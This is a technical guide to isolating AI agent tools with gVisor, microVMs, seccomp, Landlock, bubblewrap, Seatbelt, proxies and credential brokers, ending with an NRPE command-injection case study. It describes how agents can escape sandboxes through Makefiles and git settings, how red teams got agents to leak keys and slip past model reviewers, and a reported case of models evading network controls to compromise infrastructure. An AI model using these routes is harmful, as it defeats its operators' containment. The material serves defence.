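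Kata Containers combines this design with ordinary container tools. It starts a lightweight virtual machine for each pod and runs existing images inside. A pod is a group of one or more containers that the management system Kubernetes handles together. Wu and colleagues describe Firecracker and Kata as the usual choice on agent platforms.

Kata and Firecracker normally need the processor's virtualisation features, which many rented cloud machines don't provide because they are virtual machines themselves. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) puts the price of the cheapest Amazon server with direct hardware access at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest ordinary one. gVisor is often the practical choice on machines without these features.

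Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor and the emulated devices. Dinaburg (2026) warns in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that a virtual machine alone may not contain an advanced agent, so the host and its virtualisation software also need prompt updates.

### What stronger isolation costs

Published start-up times differ widely, mainly because researchers time different things. Moore and Zenla measured a complete container start with the image already on the machine. *Nanvix* (2026) measured the time from a request to the first reply from a small web server, including network setup. *Sandlock* gives rounded figures. The table shows milliseconds:

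| | Moore and Zenla | *Nanvix* | *Sandlock* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | – | 3 | – |
| Docker | 572 | – | about 300 (rootless) |
| gVisor | 684 | 161 | about 200 |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 | – | – |
| Firecracker | 2,422 | 1,055 | about 100 |
| Firecracker from a snapshot | – | 69 | – |

The three Firecracker results are compatible. Anthropic gives a boot time of under 125 milliseconds for the virtual machine itself, and *Sandlock*'s figure is close to that. The longer times are more useful for planning because they include more of the work needed before a tool can run. All three research teams built competing systems, so their comparisons call for some caution. Still, Moore and Zenla found that gVisor added only about a tenth of a second to Docker's start-up, while the virtual machines added more than a second.

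Most of that second can be avoided by restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a virtual machine that has already started. *Nanvix* reports that Firecracker restored one in 69 milliseconds. Every machine restored from a snapshot starts with the same memory, so the snapshot shouldn't contain keys or user data. The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox supports another option, a pool of sandboxes started before anyone needs them.

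Storage can affect container startup time more than the choice between Docker and gVisor. Khan (2026) found in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* that Docker took 1,157 milliseconds to start a container from a cloud hard disk, about twice as long as from an SSD. On the SSD, startup time varied by 2.5% between images of 5 MB and 155 MB, so shrinking an image that is already on the host barely speeds up startup.

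Whether half a second is acceptable depends on the tool. In *AgentLens*, the median `grep` call took 2.9 milliseconds and the median `pip` call, which typically installs Python packages, took 4.2 seconds. Starting a new container for each call would make a search take more than a hundred times as long, but would only modestly lengthen a package installation. For quick tools, one container can serve a whole session, although one call can then affect the next. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends discarding the sandbox after each session so that nothing passes from one user to another.

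For longer tasks, the choice of container runtime may hardly matter. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that initialising the container and the agent took 31–48% of total task time, in tasks that typically lasted 5 to 11 minutes. That is more than a minute, far longer than any start-up time in the table, so most of it was probably spent on other preparation. Preparing images and packages in advance would save more time than switching to a faster runtime.

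gVisor slows a running program more when the program makes frequent requests to the kernel. In Moore and Zenla's test of pure calculation, gVisor and Kata were within 1% of Docker. In their test of serving 10,000 web requests, the result was 15 milliseconds for Docker and 220 for gVisor, and Kata was much closer to Docker. Compiling the Linux kernel was slow under both gVisor and Kata. Moore and Zenla's own product took 5% longer than Docker, but was 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata.

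These differences can be negligible in an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads in a healthcare deployment. Each model response took 500–3,000 milliseconds, so neither slowdown meaningfully affected response times. A test suite that opens thousands of small files would be affected more, so the developer of `run_tests` should time the suite under gVisor before choosing it.

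MicroVMs also use more memory. Anthropic gives an overhead of less than 5 MiB for Firecracker, but this excludes memory used by the guest's kernel and programs. Wu and colleagues point out that the host often keeps memory reserved for a virtual machine after a tool has finished with it. Their method for reclaiming idle memory reduced total memory use by 34–45% with three coding agents and added 1–5% to their running time. An operator with one agent can ignore the extra memory use, but it limits how many agents a shared server can run at once.

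A microVM doesn't protect access that its workload receives from outside. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, had a flaw in how it authorised the use of API keys outside the virtual machine. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a modified third-party add-on could make it send a key to an unapproved destination without anyone escaping the virtual machine. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026.

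## Sandboxing one process without a container

The kernel features that Docker combines also work separately. A process sandbox applies a few of them to a single command, which still uses the host's programs and files. The sandbox needs no image or background service, and it starts much faster than a container.

### Limits set between `fork` and `execve`

A tool server can restrict a command between `fork` and `execve`, the two calls that start it. The child process is still running the server's trusted code at that point, so it can give up rights before `execve` replaces that code with a program such as Git.

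Sandlock, an open-source sandbox for commands that agents run, works this way. Docs.rs' *sandlock-cli 0.8.2*, the project's own guide, gives the order of the steps. Leaving out an optional one, the child:

1. moves into its own process group, so that the parent can later stop the whole group;
2. sets `no_new_privs`, the kernel flag behind systemd's `NoNewPrivileges`;
3. limits its own access to files and ports with Landlock;
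4. installs a seccomp filter;
5. waits until the parent has started a supervisor process;
6. closes every inherited file except the three standard streams;
7. calls `execve`.

A process must set the `no_new_privs` flag before applying its limits, because the kernel normally refuses both Landlock and seccomp to an ordinary process without it. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the rule exists because a filter can make a system call appear to succeed when nothing has happened. A setuid program might try to drop its root rights under such a filter, get a false success and carry on as root. With the flag set, the program never receives root rights.

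`execve` replaces the program but keeps the limits, because the kernel attaches them to the process. Every process that Git starts inherits them, and none can remove them. If a hostile repository makes Git start a shell, the shell can do no more than Git could. The tool server keeps its own rights because the limits apply only to the child process and its descendants.

Step 6 matters because Landlock, like ordinary file permissions, doesn't affect files that are already open. When a server restricts itself, Landlock by default covers only the thread that requests it and any threads or processes it starts later, so the server's other threads keep their full access. Newer kernels offer an option that covers all of the server's threads at once.

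### What seccomp and Landlock can block

seccomp attaches a small filter program to a process, and the kernel runs the filter at every system call. The filter sees the call's number, the processor architecture and up to six argument values. It can allow the call, make it fail, kill the process or forward the call to a supervisor for a decision.

When a program opens a file, though, the argument is only the memory address of the path, and a filter can't read what is stored there. It can stop a process from opening any file, but it can't allow the repository and block an SSH key. This restriction is deliberate, since another thread could change the path after the check and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce how much kernel code a process can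 reach, as Docker's updated profiles did by blocking access to the feature that Copy Fail exploited.

Linux man-pages strongly recommends an allowlist of system calls, because a blocklist needs an update whenever Linux adds a dangerous call. Some processors also accept a second set of numbers for the same calls, and a blocklist that omits them is easy to bypass. Sandlock still uses a blocklist, presumably so that compilers and test runners keep working.

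Landlock can restrict access by file path. A process lists directories and the actions it will need in each, such as reading or executing files, and the kernel then refuses those actions everywhere else. Linux 5.13 introduced these file rules, and 6.7 added rules for TCP ports. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) documents later versions that also cover UDP ports, Unix sockets and, most recently, capabilities and namespaces. The namespace rules can stop a confined process from creating the network namespace that the IPv6 flaw required.

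Landlock still has gaps:

- Its network rules name ports, not addresses. A process with permission to use port 443 can connect to an attacker's server on that port.
- It can't block `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions. Under the developer's account, a hijacked tool could make a private key readable to other users even though it couldn't read the key itself. A seccomp filter can close this gap by refusing `chmod` altogether.
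- Older versions don't cover Unix sockets that have a path, such as Docker's. A confined process whose account belongs to the `docker` group could then request an unconfined container. Sandlock's guide mentions only the rule for abstract sockets, which have no path, so its users should test whether Docker's socket is out of reach.

Developers also have to decide what happens on an older kernel. Salaün recommends applying whatever rules the kernel supports, and the sample code continues without a sandbox if it supports none. That makes sense for an application that adds Landlock as an extra precaution, but a tool server that depends on the limits should refuse to run the command. Sandlock refuses by default on kernels older than 6.12, although Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026) lets a developer relax individual protections.

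### A private file view with bubblewrap

bubblewrap, which runs as the command `bwrap`, hides files instead of refusing access to them. It creates a mount namespace that contains only an empty file system in memory, and the caller adds what the command needs. This command runs `commit_history`:

```
bwrap --unshare-all \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
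  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --ro-bind /srv/repos/shop /srv/repos/shop \
  --new-session --die-with-parent \
  /usr/bin/git --no-pager -c safe.directory=/srv/repos/shop \
  -C /srv/repos/shop log --no-show-signature --max-count=20
```

`--unshare-all` gives the command its own namespaces, including those for processes, network and users. Git therefore has no outside network connection and can't access the server's process or read its environment. The first `--ro-bind` makes the host's programs and libraries available read-only, and the two `--symlink` options put the libraries at the paths programs use on current distributions. `--proc` adds a process list that covers only the sandbox, and `--dev` adds a minimal set of devices such as `/dev/null`. The second `--ro-bind` adds the repository. The developer's home directory and `/etc` don't exist in the sandbox.

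`--new-session` disconnects the command from the terminal. Otherwise, according to Debian's manual page, a sandboxed program could inject input into the terminal, where a shell outside the sandbox might run it. `--die-with-parent` kills everything in the sandbox if `bwrap` or the server dies. This prevents a timeout from leaving Git running, which can happen with Docker.

The server should start `bwrap` with the same three environment variables as before, because the command inherits `bwrap`'s environment. bubblewrap sets no memory limit, but systemd's limit on the `history` service still applies.

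According to its documentation, bubblewrap isn't a ready-made sandbox, and its protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to it. For example, replacing the repository's path with `/` would let Git read every file its account can. bubblewrap also relies on user namespaces, which Ubuntu has restricted since version 23.10. On releases before 25.04, an administrator may have to install a security profile before bubblewrap works.

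### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS has a sandbox called Seatbelt. The command `sandbox-exec` reads a policy file, applies it to itself and then runs the requested program, which inherits the limits. This policy lets a command write only in one project and blocks its network access:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/shop"))
(deny network*)
```

Where rules conflict, the last match wins, so the fourth line makes an exception to the third.

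The second line allows everything else, including messages to macOS's background services. This is risky because a process can use some of these services to start a program outside the sandbox. A stricter policy begins with `(deny default)` and lists each permitted service, but it takes testing to find out which ones a developer's tools need. Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, though current products still rely on it.

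### A profile for every call, inside a fixed maximum

The launcher sets the limits each time it starts a child process, so they can change from one call to the next. Suppose `commit_history` served ten repositories. The `history` account would need permission to read all ten, but the server could put the `bwrap` arguments before Git's and expose only the repository named in the call. The server has to choose the path from its own list, because a model that could write the arguments could also give itself more access.

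This leaves the server unconfined. An attacker who exploits a bug in its request handling can start programs without `bwrap`. Sandlock can address this by nesting one sandbox inside another. An outer sandbox starts the tool server and limits what everything under it can access, for example to reading `/usr` and all ten repositories. For each call, the server starts an inner sandbox that permits one repository. Landlock allows an access only if every layer permits it, so if an inner profile lists the developer's home directory by mistake, the command still can't open it. The outer sandbox also still confines a hijacked server that skips the inner one. Landlock supports up to 16 layers.

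Sandlock has the kernel enforce fixed rules about paths and ports, and uses its supervisor for decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which host it contacts or how much memory it requests. A thread can have only one seccomp filter that reports to a supervisor, so when sandboxes are nested, the outer one has to be simpler than the inner one. In the guide's example, the outer sandbox runs without such a filter, so it can't limit memory or distinguish between hosts.

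A supervisor can read memory that a filter can't, but this brings back the risk that the memory changes between the check and the use. In *Sandlock*, the supervisor avoids this for network connections by copying the destination address once, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself. Before inspecting a new program's arguments, the supervisor freezes every process that could alter them, and it refuses the launch if it can't freeze them all.

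The supervisor can also keep a command's file changes in a separate directory, then apply them if the command succeeds or discard them if it fails. A dry run lists the changes without applying any. The supervisor's memory limit is weaker than a container's because it counts only the memory a program requests through certain system calls. *Sandlock* recommends using control groups against code that tries to exhaust memory.

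The evidence that Sandlock works comes from its developers, who ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and starting too many processes. All ten gave the intended result. This shows that the rules take effect, but nobody tried to break out of the sandbox. Python, Node.js, `make` and `pytest` ran unmodified once the developers granted access to temporary directories, so `run_tests` would probably work too.

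### Zed's sandbox

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, sandboxes the agent's terminal commands with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, a command can by default read most of the file system but write only in the open project and a temporary directory. It has no network access and can't open Unix sockets. The user can approve more access for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently.

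As in Codex's Windows sandbox, this broad read access lets a hijacked command pass private files to the model through its output.

Zed never lets a sandboxed command write to the project's `.git` directory, even if the user approves writing everywhere else. As in Codex, this keeps an attacker from planting scripts there. But it also prevents the agent from committing its work inside the sandbox, so users have a regular reason to approve running commands outside it.

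The sandbox covers only the agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages. Zed describes several ways an agent can get around it without breaking any rule. The agent can add a command to a Makefile, which runs unconfined when the user next types `make`. It can write a Rust macro that the editor executes when it analyses the code. It can also create a nested repository with Git settings that specify a program to run. Some shell prompts call Git every time they appear, so that program could run without the user typing a command. Any sandbox that lets an agent edit files the user later runs has this weakness, and the main defence is to review the changes first.

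The protection also differs between platforms:

- On macOS, Zed permits only a list of system services and excludes those that can start programs outside the sandbox.
- On Linux, Zed rejects copies of `bwrap` that run as root through the setuid mark, because a root program would then process arguments that the model had influenced. If no usable copy exists, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and show a warning in its output. Anyone who relies on the sandbox should confirm that `bwrap` works.
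- On Windows, Zed can confine a command only inside WSL, Microsoft's Linux environment. If the project is on the Windows drive, Zed can't guarantee that an approved path will keep pointing to the same file, so a command might write outside its permitted directories. Zed's developers tried to exploit this and failed. Network access under WSL is all or nothing.

### Accounts, containers and process sandboxes compared

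| | Restricted account | Docker container | Process sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights needed for set-up | Administrator, once per account | Control of Docker, usually equivalent to root; less with a rootless engine | None for seccomp and Landlock; bubblewrap needs user namespaces |
| Start-up time | Close to an ordinary process | 307 ms on Docs.rs | Sandlock: 7 ms, against 2 ms unconfined, on Docs.rs; bubblewrap: about 30 ms in *Sandlock* |
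| Strength against kernel flaws | Low, with no filter on system calls | Moderate, with a default seccomp filter | Depends on the filter; bubblewrap adds none by default |
| Access to the user's real files | Files whose permissions admit the account | Directories the launcher mounts | Used in place, within the listed paths |

The Sandlock and Docker times on Docs.rs come from running `echo` on one workstation. The bubblewrap figure is less reliable, because *Sandlock* gives no method for it. The five milliseconds Sandlock adds are negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

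All three methods run the command on the host's kernel. *Sandlock* does not try to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and it recommends a microVM for hostile code from several customers. `run_tests` should still run in gVisor or a microVM if strangers can edit the tests.

For `commit_history`, the best arrangement is to run the server as the `history` user and each call in a process sandbox. If the sandbox profile is too broad, Git can still read only what `history` can, which is far less than the developer's whole home directory.

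## Limiting network access, credentials and shared files

A well-confined process can still do harm through whatever its sandbox lets it reach. For example, a hypothetical tool, `open_issue`, reports bugs in the shop project's issue tracker on GitHub. Unlike `commit_history`, it needs a network connection and an access token. If the tracker is public, an attacker who takes over the tool's process can leak a private file by posting it as the text of an issue, without needing a kernel flaw.

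### Network access through a proxy

The safest starting point is to block all outgoing connections and permit only the ones in the tool's profile. An open network allows both data theft and a reverse shell, in which a hijacked process connects to the attacker's machine and runs the commands it receives.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested several agents. Where a strict network block applied, the testers had to work through the agent. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, partly because they had to restart sessions when the agent began refusing requests.

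A firewall can enforce the block, but it is too coarse for the exceptions. *proxy agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that allows connections to `api.anthropic.com`, which permits every model, operation and credential that the service accepts. An HTTP proxy, a program that forwards web requests, can also check the method and path. For `open_issue`, it could allow only this request and refuse everything else, including a request to delete the repository:

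```
POST https://api.github.com/repos/example/shop/issues
```

The process must have no way around the proxy. Environment variables that name a proxy don't ensure this, as OpenAI found with its first Windows sandbox. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* notes that `fetch()` in Node.js ignores these variables by default. If the container has no network and reaches the proxy only through a Unix socket, a program that ignores the variables fails to connect.

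Encryption limits what a proxy can inspect. With HTTPS, a program normally requests a tunnel to a named host through the proxy and then encrypts everything it sends, so the proxy can read the host name but not the method or path. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that a process could use domain fronting, which means giving the proxy the name of a permitted host and then requesting a different site from the same provider inside the encrypted connection.

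The proxy has to decrypt the real request to check it. Programs in the sandbox will accept this only if the administrator installs the proxy's certificate authority there. The proxy can then read every password and document that passes through it, so it needs as much protection as the keys.

DNS lookups can also leak data, because an attacker who runs a domain's name server can receive information hidden in the names a process looks up. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, Docker Sandboxes sends lookups to an internal resolver that enforces the network policy.

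Permitting a service gives the process access to everything that service can do. An attacker's code can include its own GitHub token, so permitting all of `github.com` may let it upload files to the attacker's repository even if the sandbox contains no credentials. Docker warns that its default allowlist includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models, including Google's file storage. Operators should remove such entries unless a tool needs them.

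Network isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal evaluations in July 2026, the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

### Credentials the process never holds

NVIDIA considers it reasonable to keep keys in environment variables when only the developer's own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can print the variables with `env`. The red team also obtained secrets when the network was closed, by staging a series of errors that seemed to come from a bad key until the agent revealed the key in its chat replies.

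Anthropic states that, by default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the parent process's environment and can read files such as `~/.aws/credentials`. Users have to change both settings to keep keys out of the sandbox.

A proxy outside the sandbox can add the key instead. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes such a system, which would handle a call to `open_issue` as follows:

1. The developer stores the GitHub token in the host's keychain.
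2. Inside the sandbox, the tool gets a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` instead of the token.
3. The tool sends its request to `api.github.com` with the placeholder in the header meant for the token.
4. The proxy on the host intercepts the request. It checks that the network policy permits the destination and that the token is meant for that host.
5. The proxy overwrites the header with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
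6. The proxy passes GitHub's reply back to the tool.

Without the check in step 4, the proxy would add the token to requests for any host, and a process could steal the token by sending a request to an attacker's server. The recent flaw in Docker Sandboxes had a similar effect.

A service can also leak a key by repeating it in an error message. Docker's proxy masks user-defined keys in the service's replies, including keys in common encodings such as base64. Docker warns that this can miss some leaks, such as a key split across two fields.

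*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested one commercial product of this kind, Corvic Security Vault. Agent code completed authenticated requests without holding a reusable key, and unrelated sites received no reusable keys. The test covered one configuration in the researchers' own account. The researchers conclude that most of the remaining risk lies in what each key permits and who authorises each action.

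An attacker who controls `open_issue` can't copy the token but can still use it through the proxy. If the proxy checks only the host name, the attacker can do anything the token allows. The token should therefore cover only issues in one repository, and the proxy should check each request's method and path. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* also limits the rate and size of requests, which slows bulk data theft. NVIDIA recommends short-lived tokens that the operator revokes when the task ends.

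A fixed tool can use a simpler design in which the sandboxed process sends only the issue's title and text to a small service outside the sandbox. That service builds the request and adds the token. Anthropic notes that this avoids intercepting encrypted traffic. This design is better for `open_issue`, but a general proxy makes more sense for a sandbox where many different programs make their own requests.

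### Local sockets

A Unix socket can connect a sandboxed process to a more powerful service outside the sandbox. Docker's socket is the extreme case, but less obvious sockets also matter.

An SSH agent is a background program that holds private keys and uses them to sign login requests. Docker Sandboxes forwards the SSH agent's socket into the sandbox by default. The keys stay on the host, but Docker warns that any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to authenticate or sign data. A hijacked process could therefore log in to any server that accepts one of those keys, if the network policy permits the connection. Users who don't need SSH should turn forwarding off.

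Rules that restrict file access don't necessarily block sockets. Varlock, a tool for managing secrets, uses a background program that decrypts them on request. A process that is denied access to that program's files can still connect to its socket and request a secret, so Varlock's sandbox blocks the connection separately. In Claude Code on Linux, socket blocking depends on an optional seccomp filter, so users should check that it is installed.

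Local MCP servers can create a similar gap. According to Docker, local stdio servers run on the host, outside the sandbox's microVM, but the agent can call them through a gateway. If someone registers the `disk_usage` server, a hijacked agent can exploit its command injection bug to run commands outside the microVM.

### Files that trusted programs run later

Zed and Codex protect the `.git` directory because a program outside the sandbox may later run what a confined process writes there. Many other files pose the same risk.

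Docker advises treating files changed in a sandbox like a contribution from an untrusted stranger. It lists build files, editor tasks, agent settings and continuous integration (CI) configuration as examples. CI runs automated builds when a developer uploads code, and its jobs may have deployment keys that the developer's computer lacks. Git hooks, the scripts that Git runs automatically, are easy to miss because they don't appear in `git diff`.

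Files outside the project can be even more useful to an attacker. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives the example of `~/.zshrc`, which runs whenever the user opens a Zsh terminal. An attacker could also put a fake `python` in `~/.local/bin`, or change `~/.gitconfig` so Git sends data to another server. Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` can keep influencing the agent in later sessions, even though they contain no program code.

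If an agent has to edit code, it can work on a copy. In Docker's clone mode, the sandbox can read the original repository but writes only to a private clone, and the developer fetches and reviews the commits afterwards. The agent can still read untracked files such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. The default mode shares the real directory, so the agent can also change a file outside the project if the directory contains a hard link to it (a second name for the same file).

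Sandboxes can also affect each other through shared files. Docker offers a shared store of agent skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents reuse. Code in a sandbox with write access could plant a script there that an agent in another sandbox later runs. Docker describes the store's default mode as read-only in one passage and read-write in another, so users should set the mode themselves.

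### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA divides its advice for coding agents into mandatory and recommended controls. Its red team considers the mandatory ones necessary against the most serious prompt injection attacks.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to approved destinations | Mandatory | Prevents data theft and reverse shells |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Keeps attackers from planting code that runs later |
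| Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides keys and details of the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Hooks, skills and start-up scripts may otherwise run unconfined |
| Use a virtual machine with its own kernel | Recommended | Agents run arbitrary code, which can attack a shared kernel |
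| Require new approval for every exception | Recommended | An attacker can exploit an earlier approval |
| Provide only the secrets a task needs, ideally through a broker | Recommended | Limits which secrets a hijacked agent can use |
| Delete or rebuild sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Old sandboxes accumulate keys, private code and tools |

NVIDIA wants the operating system, not the application, to enforce the limits on files and connections.

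The guidance has four tiers of permissions. The first consists of company-wide prohibitions that no user can override. The second lets the agent read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions, such as reading one SSH key. The fourth requires the user's approval each time for everything else. The agent may not edit configuration files even with approval, so users must edit them by hand.

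The list is based on the red team's experience, not on a controlled comparison. It also seems to rank reads too leniently, since agents in the team's later tests revealed secrets through chat despite a network block. On a machine that holds keys or customer data, blocking unnecessary reads should be mandatory too.

### Text that a tool returns

Tool output can expose the model to hostile instructions. `commit_history` returns commit messages, so anyone who can commit to the repository can send text to the model. The server can't reliably remove hostile instructions, because they are written in ordinary language. But it can return the date and subject in separate fields, strip control characters and label the text as data from the repository.

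The client can add its own checks. For example, Claude Code scans tool results for signs of injection and warns the model when it finds any. Such checks can miss an attack, so the limits on the next tool call should be set as if the model has already followed the attacker's instructions.

The 64 KB output limit in the profile for `commit_history` keeps a result from overfilling the model's input and caps how much stolen data one result can carry to someone chatting with the agent. The server has to apply the limit while it reads the output. The `run` function shown earlier collects all output in memory first, so a program that prints continuously could exhaust the server's memory before the ten-second timeout. A safer version would stop the program as soon as its output exceeds the limit.

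### When human approval helps

Human approval works best when requests are rare, have serious consequences and are easy to understand. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% said they take more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

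Many approval prompts are hard to judge because they show a command instead of its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents in which agents mishandled files. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. Some incidents involved both.

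People also stop reading prompts that appear too often, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

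The testers had no data of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans may contain more mistakes, but they also describe the work in terms a developer can judge.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review an agent's actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

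Anthropic's alternative, having a model review each action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that this is better than constant prompts but notes that it still lets 11% through. NVIDIA's red team repeatedly got past model-based reviewers by making harmful requests look like routine work. Automatic review is useful alongside a sandbox but can't replace one.

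Developers also disagree about how long an approval should last. NVIDIA argues that software should never store approvals, because if a user once lets an agent edit `~/.zshrc` for a good reason, an attacker could use the stored approval to add code to the file later. Claude Code remembers an approved network host, so later commands can use it without another prompt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found the same split in research systems. IsolateGPT and GAAP turn a user's decision into a rule for later requests, while Prudentia asks again for every query.

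The case for lasting approval is that repeated prompts wear people down until they allow everything. Claude Code's figures support this. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested lasting permission rules on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who set rules in advance blocked 40% of the excess actions, while those who reviewed each action individually blocked 60%. Yan placed some later participants directly in the rules group, so the assignment was not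 fully random.

The result is weak evidence against lasting approval, because people rarely gave it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and individually approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead. The study mainly shows that letting people write rules doesn't help much if the rules leave most decisions to them.

How much an approval covers matters more than how long it lasts. A permanent rule that lets `open_issue` send one kind of request to one repository is safe enough, and NVIDIA's own third tier contains such exceptions. A permanent rule that allows Python is dangerous, and so is a single approval to run an unread script outside the sandbox. Claude Code may request such an approval when a command fails inside its sandbox, unless an administrator disables the option. Lasting permissions should therefore go into the tool's profile after a developer has reviewed them,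 and an approval given during a task should cover only the action shown.

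## Worked example: an allowlisted health-check command

A health check tests whether a service is working. It usually only has to send one request to one address and wait a few seconds for the reply, so its permission profile is very short. Attackers have still used health-check software to run their own commands, and the best-documented case is much older than AI agents.

### NRPE and client-supplied arguments

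NRPE (Nagios Remote Plugin Executor) runs checks on a machine when a separate monitoring server requests them. An administrator lists the permitted checks in a file on the monitored machine. *Sample NRPE Config File* (Galstad, 2011) defines one called `check_load`, which runs a script that compares the machine's load with fixed warning and critical levels. The monitoring server sends only the name, and the file supplies the script's full path and all its arguments. The file also sets a 60-second limit on each check and has NRPE run under an account called `nagios`. According to Nagios' *NRPE SECURITY README*, NRPE cannot run as root.

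This is much the same design as `commit_history`. Since version 2.0, however, a client can send arguments, which NRPE inserts wherever the administrator has written `$ARG1$`, `$ARG2$` and so on. One definition can then serve many thresholds or disks. Nagios warns that administrators should treat the feature as a security risk and use it only if they know what they are doing. It works only in copies of NRPE compiled with support for it, and only when `dont_blame_nrpe` is set to 1. Galstad's sample file turns the option on, directly below the warning in capitals.

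NRPE inserts the arguments into a shell command, so an attacker could use them to inject other commands. To prevent this, NRPE discards any request that contains a character from a list of "nasty metacharacters", such as a semicolon, a pipe or a backtick.

*OSEC-2013-01* (Pereira, 2013) reported that the list didn't stop command substitution with `$(...)`. NRPE 2.14 fixed this. The list also omitted the newline character, which ends one command and starts another just as a semicolon does. This second flaw became known in 2014 and affected version 2.15 and earlier.

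Nagios disputed that the second omission was a flaw. Carpenter (2014), in *Re*, a message to a public security mailing list, summarised the company's reply to an earlier private report. Nagios called newlines "expected behavior" because clients could use them to separate arguments. It recommended quoting the argument as `"$ARG1$"` in the configuration, so that the shell would treat a newline as part of the argument. Carpenter had suggested adding the newline to the list, but agreed that quoting solved the immediate problem. Nagios had promised to improve its documentation and sample configuration, but had not done so a month later.

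NVD's *CVE-2014-2913 Detail* (2014) still marks the flaw as disputed, partly because it affects only administrators who turned on the option despite the warning. That reason is accurate, but the warning did not protect everyone. In Red Hat's public record of the flaw, one administrator reported that attackers had compromised several systems over a weekend. In kolio's *NRPE vulnerability*, a user asked about a patch. A Nagios employee had no date for one and advised hard-coding the commands, which means going back to checks without client arguments.

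Nagios later added the newline to its list of blocked characters. However, usd HeroLab's *usd-2020-0002 (CVE-2020-6581)* describes how NRPE 3.2.1 read `\n` as a backslash and the letter n, rather than a newline, when the list came from the configuration file. An administrator who copied the default list into the file and added an asterisk to make it stricter would therefore have allowed newlines again.

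The quoting advice is also outdated. Quoting works only if a client cannot send its own quotation marks. The 2014 list blocked double quotes, but the list in Nagios' current security file does not.

Debian responded by compiling its NRPE package without support for arguments. According to Launchpad's *Request contained command arguments*, Ubuntu restored the feature for users who depended on it but left it off by default. A rewrite, *nrpe ng*, removes the cause by passing each argument to the check without inserting it into a line of text. Nagios has deprecated the original, which now receives only security fixes.

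### What the restricted account still limited

All three flaws let an attacker run commands, but only as `nagios`. In usd HeroLab's demonstration, the injected command `id` returned user ID 998, an ordinary account. The attacker could read whatever `nagios` could and use the machine's network connection, but could not replace system programs or read the password hashes without exploiting another flaw.

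An administrator can weaken this protection with a single setting. Galstad's file shows how to put `sudo` in front of every check, with a rule that lets `nagios` run anything in the plug-in directory as root. An attacker who took over `nagios` could then run any of those plug-ins as root with arguments of their choice.

A restricted account can also inherit a way to become root. Performance Co-Pilot (PCP), another monitoring service, has a component that runs the program `ss` to list network connections and lets clients set a filter. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-16524 PCP* (2026) explains that the code checked the filter but inverted the result, so it rejected safe filters and passed dangerous ones to a shell. Injected commands ran under the component's account, normally `pcp`.

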